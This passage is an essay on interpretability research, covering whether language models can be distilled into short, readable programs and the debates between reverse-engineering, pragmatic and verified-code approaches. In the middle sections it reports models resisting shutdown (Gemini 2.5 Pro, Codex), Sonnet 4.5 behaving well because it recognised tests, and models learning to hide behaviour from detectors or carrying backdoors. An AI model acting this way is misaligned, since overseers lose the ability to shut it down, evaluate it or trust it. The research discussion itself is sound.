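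An exact description of the network could also leave out the weights and keep the training script and the corpus. With the same random numbers and the same arithmetic, the script would reproduce the network exactly. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, so this description is far longer than the weights if the corpus counts towards its length. If everyone already has the corpus, it is by far the shortest exact description of the network, but it explains little more about the network's behaviour than Karpathy's file does.

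Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, draws the same distinction between training procedure and trained model when discussing Legg's theorem. Wyeth also mentions the standard result that data compressed as far as possible look like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. The shortest program for language is therefore unlikely to be the most readable one, since readable code repeats itself, uses long names and keeps separate things separate, all of which take extra bits.

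A long program can be readable if people can find the part they need and change it safely. Probably nobody understands all of a game engine such as Unity, but programmers modify such engines regularly. In one thought experiment, ChatGPT is written entirely in clean Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a rhyme checker and a huge list of facts. If someone changed the entry "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada", penguins would start to appear in the program's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. Most of the million pages could be a list of such facts.

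The difficult part is the code that uses the list, and nobody has shown that this code could be short. It would have to determine when a fact is relevant, how much weight to give it and what to do when it conflicts with another fact.

### Whether inscrutability is inevitable

Contributors to LessWrong have argued for years about whether any system with a language model's abilities would be equally hard to read. One side holds that the complexity comes from the subject matter. People write about all kinds of real and imaginary things, so any model that predicts all human text as well as GPT-4 must represent a great deal of the world. On this view, large matrices are among the easier forms to study. A brain also consists of many simple connected units, but it is harder to study because its neurons fire at different times and nobody can copy out the strengths of their connections.

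A comment under Wyeth's post makes the same point about a hand-built AI. If its source code contains facts such as "tires are usually black", the code will be extremely long, because there are so many facts like this. Otherwise, the code must be an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3's learning algorithm already was.

Critics of this view reply that a model's design, as well as its subject matter, makes it hard to follow. Transformers use the same few operations for grammar, facts and reasoning, and superposition mixes unrelated features together. A design with separate modules might be easier to follow. Another reply is that a simpler model that predicts as well as GPT-4 is very likely possible. A more modest hope is that only the model's knowledge has to be complicated, while the procedure that uses it to make decisions could be simple.

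Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are good evidence for the critics. Their circuits were much smaller than those of equally good dense models, so part of the difficulty must come from the form of the network. The bit estimates support the other side about knowledge, because no change of form would make a million pages of unrelated facts short. Both positions can be true, and the main open question is how much complexity would remain in a well-designed system.

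Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes the assumption that symbolic systems are more readable than deep learning systems. In his example, a diagram shows that the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Labels such as "rain" and "sprinkler" make the diagram readable, but the calculations never use them. If random strings replaced the labels, the system would behave identically and a reader would have little idea what it was about. Wentworth argues that checking whether a node labelled "tree" really represents trees is the same problem as finding out what a neuron represents.

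This warning applies to recovered programs, because researchers usually name the variables themselves. The binary addition program that MIPS extracted is much easier to read once one of its variables is named `carry`. But a reader can confirm from the formula that this variable behaves exactly as a carry should. There is far less to check when the name labels a node in a diagram with five arrows.

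A commenter under Wentworth's post agreed with the argument but found the title too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. A system with 5 of them is easier to understand than one with 5,000, but neither a system with a trillion nor one with a quadrillion is readable. Another comparison from these debates is between an image classifier with 100 million weights and 5 million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names. The Python would be only somewhat easier to work with.

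### The cost of finding the program

Even if a readable equivalent exists, finding it may be infeasible. For example, any network whose neurons set negative values to zero has an exact equivalent as a decision tree. But the tree may be extremely large, and an algorithm that learns trees directly from text might never find it in practice. Friedman and colleagues encountered this problem on a small scale. Their restricted transformers could express a perfect program for reversing a sequence, but training almost never found it.

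Access to a trained network should make the search easier. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, works out when it does. He defines distillation as finding a model g, from a chosen class of simpler models, that rarely disagrees with a given model f:

error = probability that g(x) ≠ f(x), for an input x drawn at random

In ordinary learning, an algorithm only gets examples with their correct labels. In distillation, it can also examine all of f, including its weights.

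His main result concerns networks that implicitly compute a small decision tree. Suppose the tree first tests whether a text contains "hungry", then whether it contains "looking for", and answers "food" if both are true. The theorem assumes that the network represents every such combination of tests linearly, meaning that some weighted sum of its activations equals 1 when both tests are true and 0 otherwise. The running time also depends on a limit on the size of the weights in these sums.

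Under this assumption, an algorithm can recover the tree in polynomial time if all combinations of input bits are equally likely. Polynomial time means that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by no more than a fixed factor. The best earlier algorithm did not need the assumption, but its running time grew faster than any polynomial. Boix-Adserà also tested the new algorithm on deep networks trained to imitate decision trees, and it recovered the trees.

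Text is a much harder case because its combinations of words are far from equally likely. For arbitrary inputs, the guaranteed running time depends on 2^r, where r is the largest number of tests on any path through the tree. If r is 40, 2^r is about a trillion. A language model may also not contain a small tree. Boix-Adserà expects that linear representations could help to extract richer kinds of program, but the theorem doesn't cover those programs.

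A second theorem gives the number of examples needed when the simpler class can match every possible f as closely as desired. The number is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of failure. For an error of 1 percent and a 1 percent chance of failure, this expression is about 460. The number doesn't depend on how large or complicated the two classes of model are. But the theorem doesn't provide an efficient algorithm, so someone might have enough examples and still be unable to compute the program.

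The guarantee also no longer holds when no program in the chosen class matches the network and distillation seeks only the best approximation. Distillation can then require many more examples, and in some settings no finite number is enough. A readable program for English would probably be an approximation, at least at first, since nobody knows a class of readable programs that contains an exact match.

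## What interpretability research can aim for

Researchers who study the inside of language models disagree about how much they need to understand. Some want a complete account of a model, while others only want to catch or prevent particular kinds of bad behaviour. These aims place very different demands on a readable program:

| Aim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Full reverse engineering | a complete description of the network's own algorithm |
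| Enumerative safety | a complete list of the network's parts, each clear enough to check for danger |
| Verified replacement | a different program that does the same job, with a proof that it obeys certain rules |
| General principles | a theory of how such networks learn and compute, without the details of each model |
| Partial tools | enough understanding of one behaviour to detect, predict or change it |

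Bushnaq's request for code that can talk lies somewhere between full reverse engineering and general principles.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, defends full reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that a model's outward behaviour often fits several explanations, for instance when researchers want to know whether the model is scheming. He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, which reveal a little on each run, whereas a debugger shows what the program is doing and can expose many wrong assumptions at once.

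Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could fail unpredictably, like software that someone fixed by changing settings until it worked.

Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible and that nobody has a watertight definition of it. Researchers can still measure progress, for example by replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and checking whether performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of, so researchers use weaker tests.

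Gao's next target is an "interpretable GPT-1", from which researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. GPT-1, from 2018, has about 117 million weights. At the storage rates measured for other models, it could hold about 15,000 to 26,000 printed pages of information. A complete description might be shorter, but it could still be far too long for one person to read carefully.

Even much smaller models are hard to understand fully. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of them, *AlgZoo*, in January 2026. One family of networks has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully understand a network with 10 weights and more or less understand one with 32, but they don't fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

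ARC has an unusually precise definition of full understanding. An explanation has to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on sample inputs. Each fact that the explanation takes from the weights counts as surprise, measured in bits. For the 10-weight network, the count is:

- 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger, in four separate cases
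- 22 bits for two pairs of coefficients that agree to about 1 part in 2,000

The total is 40 bits. ARC calls an explanation complete if the total, including any remaining surprise at the network's actual accuracy, is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

In the 432-weight network, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One of them roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the small errors in the description grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC also designed a 22-neuron network by hand that does the task with 99 percent accuracy, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained network. People can therefore design a more accurate program for a task without understanding the one that training found.

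ARC's definition also doesn't require a complete explanation to be short. The limit on its length depends on how much optimisation went into the model, so an explanation of a large language model could run to billions of bits and still count as full understanding. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### Why Neel Nanda's team changed course

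Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse engineer models almost completely. The interviewer Robert Wiblin sums up Nanda's later view as a warning that the most ambitious vision is probably dead. In December 2025, the team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on current models that would show progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

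The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's misalignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. It had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference, known as a steering vector, from the model's activations during the tests, misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent.

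The vector could have caused some of that misbehaviour, although Nanda's team doubts it. The researchers understood the model only very incompletely. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than a vector from a single pair of prompts. Nanda said in a talk that the field's ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for this problem.

Another investigation studied a model's behaviour without examining its internals. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found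 that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

Nanda's team also regrets spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing what better scores would allow anyone to do. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

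The team gives several reasons for doubting that full reverse engineering is within reach. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct a network's activations with large errors. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. Models increasingly work over many steps, with tools and randomly sampled text, so there is more to explain. Models designed to be readable remain too expensive at frontier scale.

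In a footnote to its post, the team says it thinks networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded mainly with the legible structure. If the team is right, a short program could capture much of what is interesting about a language model but still predict text noticeably worse than the model does. The team's view is an impression from years of research rather than a measurement, but it fits the results on attention heads and word-sequence rules.

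Critics worry that the new approach will discourage research that improves understanding but has no immediate use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods carry extra overhead but have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the research that survives is whatever raised the score, whether or not it produced understanding. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Nanda's team accepts that open-ended curiosity can lead to breakthroughs, but suggests checking after about two weeks whether it has been productive.

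A more specific worry, raised in the comments on Gao's post, is that if developers use a detector to train bad behaviour out of a model, they also reward the model for hiding that behaviour from the detector. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade, though nobody has shown this for a large model.

In practice, the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Nanda's team calls reverse engineering one bet among several. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* likewise calls its work "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go. Since the change of course, Josh Engels, who works with Nanda, has posted research on getting a general picture of how a model behaves in training, tests or real use, including what causes a particular behaviour.

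### Complex systems and short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott would cut back mechanistic interpretability much further. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems, with many weak connections between huge numbers of parts. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists seldom explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over another.

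Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could explain an advanced model's behaviour in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, when its weights take up terabytes. If someone could, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. A short explanation would tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Requiring a human-readable program to fit in a paragraph is too strict, since people can read and correct the English Resource Grammar, which is vastly longer. A readable version can also be less efficient than the original. Gao and colleagues' sparse models are easier to read than dense ones but take far more compute to run.

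The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Gao and colleagues used a short description to predict that their Python model would close long nested lists wrongly, so an explanation can reveal an unusual failure. But that was one behaviour of a small model. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

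Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change behaviour. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 is a tool of this kind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for an "MRI for AI". Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

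The linguist Christopher Potts is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on living things. Full access to a network makes experiments easier, but it doesn't make a complete description of the network any shorter. Biologists have also made most of their progress without a complete description of any animal.

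Potts concedes that interpretability has done little for safety so far. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. If Potts were responsible for a model's safety, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. This happened with Sonnet 4.5, and a simple tool that worked on the model's activations helped to repair the tests.

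### Replacing the network with verified code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would rather build advanced AI from proof-carrying code than run powerful neural networks. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run only this kind of code.

Neural networks would still discover the algorithms. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because gradient descent makes them easy to train, improving all the weights a little at a time. Once training ends, that advantage is gone, and ordinary software could run the same algorithm just as efficiently. A network's power therefore doesn't depend on its opacity.

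They suggest that a language model could write the code directly, or that another AI could extract it from a trained network. Tegmark later helped develop MIPS, which extracted code from trained networks for about half of its small test tasks.

People would not have to read all of this code if they understood the specification and trusted the program that checks the proof. That program can be very short. One checker for general mathematics has 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect rapid progress in automated proving, since AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check.

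The specification is a bigger obstacle because nobody can state precisely what makes a story good or a piece of advice harmless, whereas a rule that nobody may log in to a computer without a valid password is fairly easy to state. A proof could still cover narrower rules, but it would guarantee nothing beyond them.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that any true safety property of a computer has a proof, because a computer has a finite number of states. But the only proof might be a check of every case, and even a small language model has far too many possible inputs for that. A practical proof needs some regular structure that lets it skip most cases, as Gross and colleagues found with their compact proofs. Verified code can therefore be long, but it can't be just a collection of unrelated exceptions.

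### Readable systems written by language models

Joar Skalse made a related proposal in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023). An opaque language model could write a readable program, which people could inspect and use in place of the model. They would not have to trust the model, just as we can trust a proof without trusting the mathematician who wrote it, because we can check each step. Skalse's example is a program for medical advice. An inspector might be able to confirm that no input would make it recommend homeopathy, which is very hard to confirm for a neural network.

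Skalse does not know whether a readable program could do every important job, such as running a company. But if no such program exists for some job, fully reverse engineering a network that does the job must also fail, because a complete readable account of the network would itself be such a program. Skalse's proposal could still succeed where reverse engineering fails. For example, ARC's researchers were able to design a network that finds the second-largest number, even though they could not explain the trained one.

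One commenter objected that a readable program with general intelligence would be much harder to build than a neural network, because all known examples of intelligence, whether brains or networks, are large, messy and full of heuristics. Skalse agreed that this is probably true to some extent, but repeated that it would be equally bad for interpretability.

Another commenter expected the program to be a heap of special rules that interact in unexpected ways, which might make it no more reliable than a network with a billion weights trained for the same task. Skalse answered that the main problem with hand-built systems was the labour they required. IBM's Watson, for example, took a large team four years, but many language models working together might do 1,000 years of programming in a weekend.

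That answer looks much better now than it did in 2023. In 2026, AI agents rewrote programs of hundreds of thousands of lines in days or months, with engineers supervising. A project like the English Resource Grammar would probably need far less human labour today. But a rewrite starts from existing code, which specifies what the program should do and gives engineers something to compare the new version with, and nobody has such code for English.

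Writing the program faster also doesn't help people read it. At one page a minute, a million pages would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Those pages might resemble Mehta and colleagues' sentiment classifier and Poesia and Sampaio's chess models, where each piece is clear but the combined effect is much harder to predict, as Skalse's critic feared.

Skalse acknowledges that an untrustworthy language model could also hide a backdoor in the program it writes, but thinks preventing this would be easier than aligning an AI that acts on its own. How hard a backdoor is to find depends on the program. If the medical program can only choose from a fixed list of treatments, an inspector can read the list. If it writes free text, it could recommend homeopathy without using the word.

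### Reading only the part that matters

Programmers can modify a game engine without reading all of it because they learn how the main parts fit together, read the part they need and rely on short descriptions of the others. A readable program for language could work the same way, with an overview, a chapter for each part and long tables of facts underneath. To find out why "food" follows "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", a reader could read the parts about hunger and searching and skip unrelated parts, such as the one about chemistry.

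A reader with one question cares about how much of the program they must read to answer it, not how long the whole program is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes total description length as a measure for researchers to reduce. It also acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human reader.

A commenter under Gao's post argued that reading only the relevant parts of a model can't give certainty, because the reader still has to show that nothing elsewhere would change the answer, and that requires knowing about the rest of the model. The commenter had once hoped that good informal arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because networks can compensate for missing parts.

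Well-organised software partly solves this problem with boundaries between its parts. If a function can affect the rest of a program only through the value it returns, a reader can ignore its inner workings. A transformer has no such boundaries, because every layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream, so a readable replacement would have to create them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest dividing code into subroutines with their own proofs, so that a reader could rely on what has been proved about a subroutine without reading its code. Without such proofs, a program's layers are very useful for answering a question or correcting a fact, but much less useful for ruling out a hidden danger.

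### If no short program exists

If no program much shorter than a language model's weights can match its abilities, no person could hold a full explanation of the model in mind. Full reverse engineering could then be achieved only in something like ARC's sense, where a computer uses an explanation that nobody reads from start to finish. If that explanation were organized in layers, people could consult parts of it.

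The list used for enumerative safety can be long, since AI systems could check millions of entries. But it must be complete, and Nanda's team reports that larger sparse autoencoders keep finding concepts that smaller ones left in their errors. Entries that are harmless alone might also be dangerous in combination. And people would have to trust the AI systems that do the checking.

The search for general principles would be least affected if a model's competence could not be distilled into a human-readable program. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a "learning mechanics" that could make interpretability's core assumptions precise and explain how mechanisms develop during training. Such a theory could be short even if a full description of what a model learns is long, just as the theory of evolution is much shorter than a description of every species. It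 would satisfy much of Bushnaq's curiosity, but a developer could not use it to determine whether one particular model contains a hidden trigger.

Partial tools would still be useful too, because they do not require a complete description, but they may miss something. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that finding a circuit for a behaviour does not show that it is the only one. A developer who disables one circuit for deception might leave another in place.
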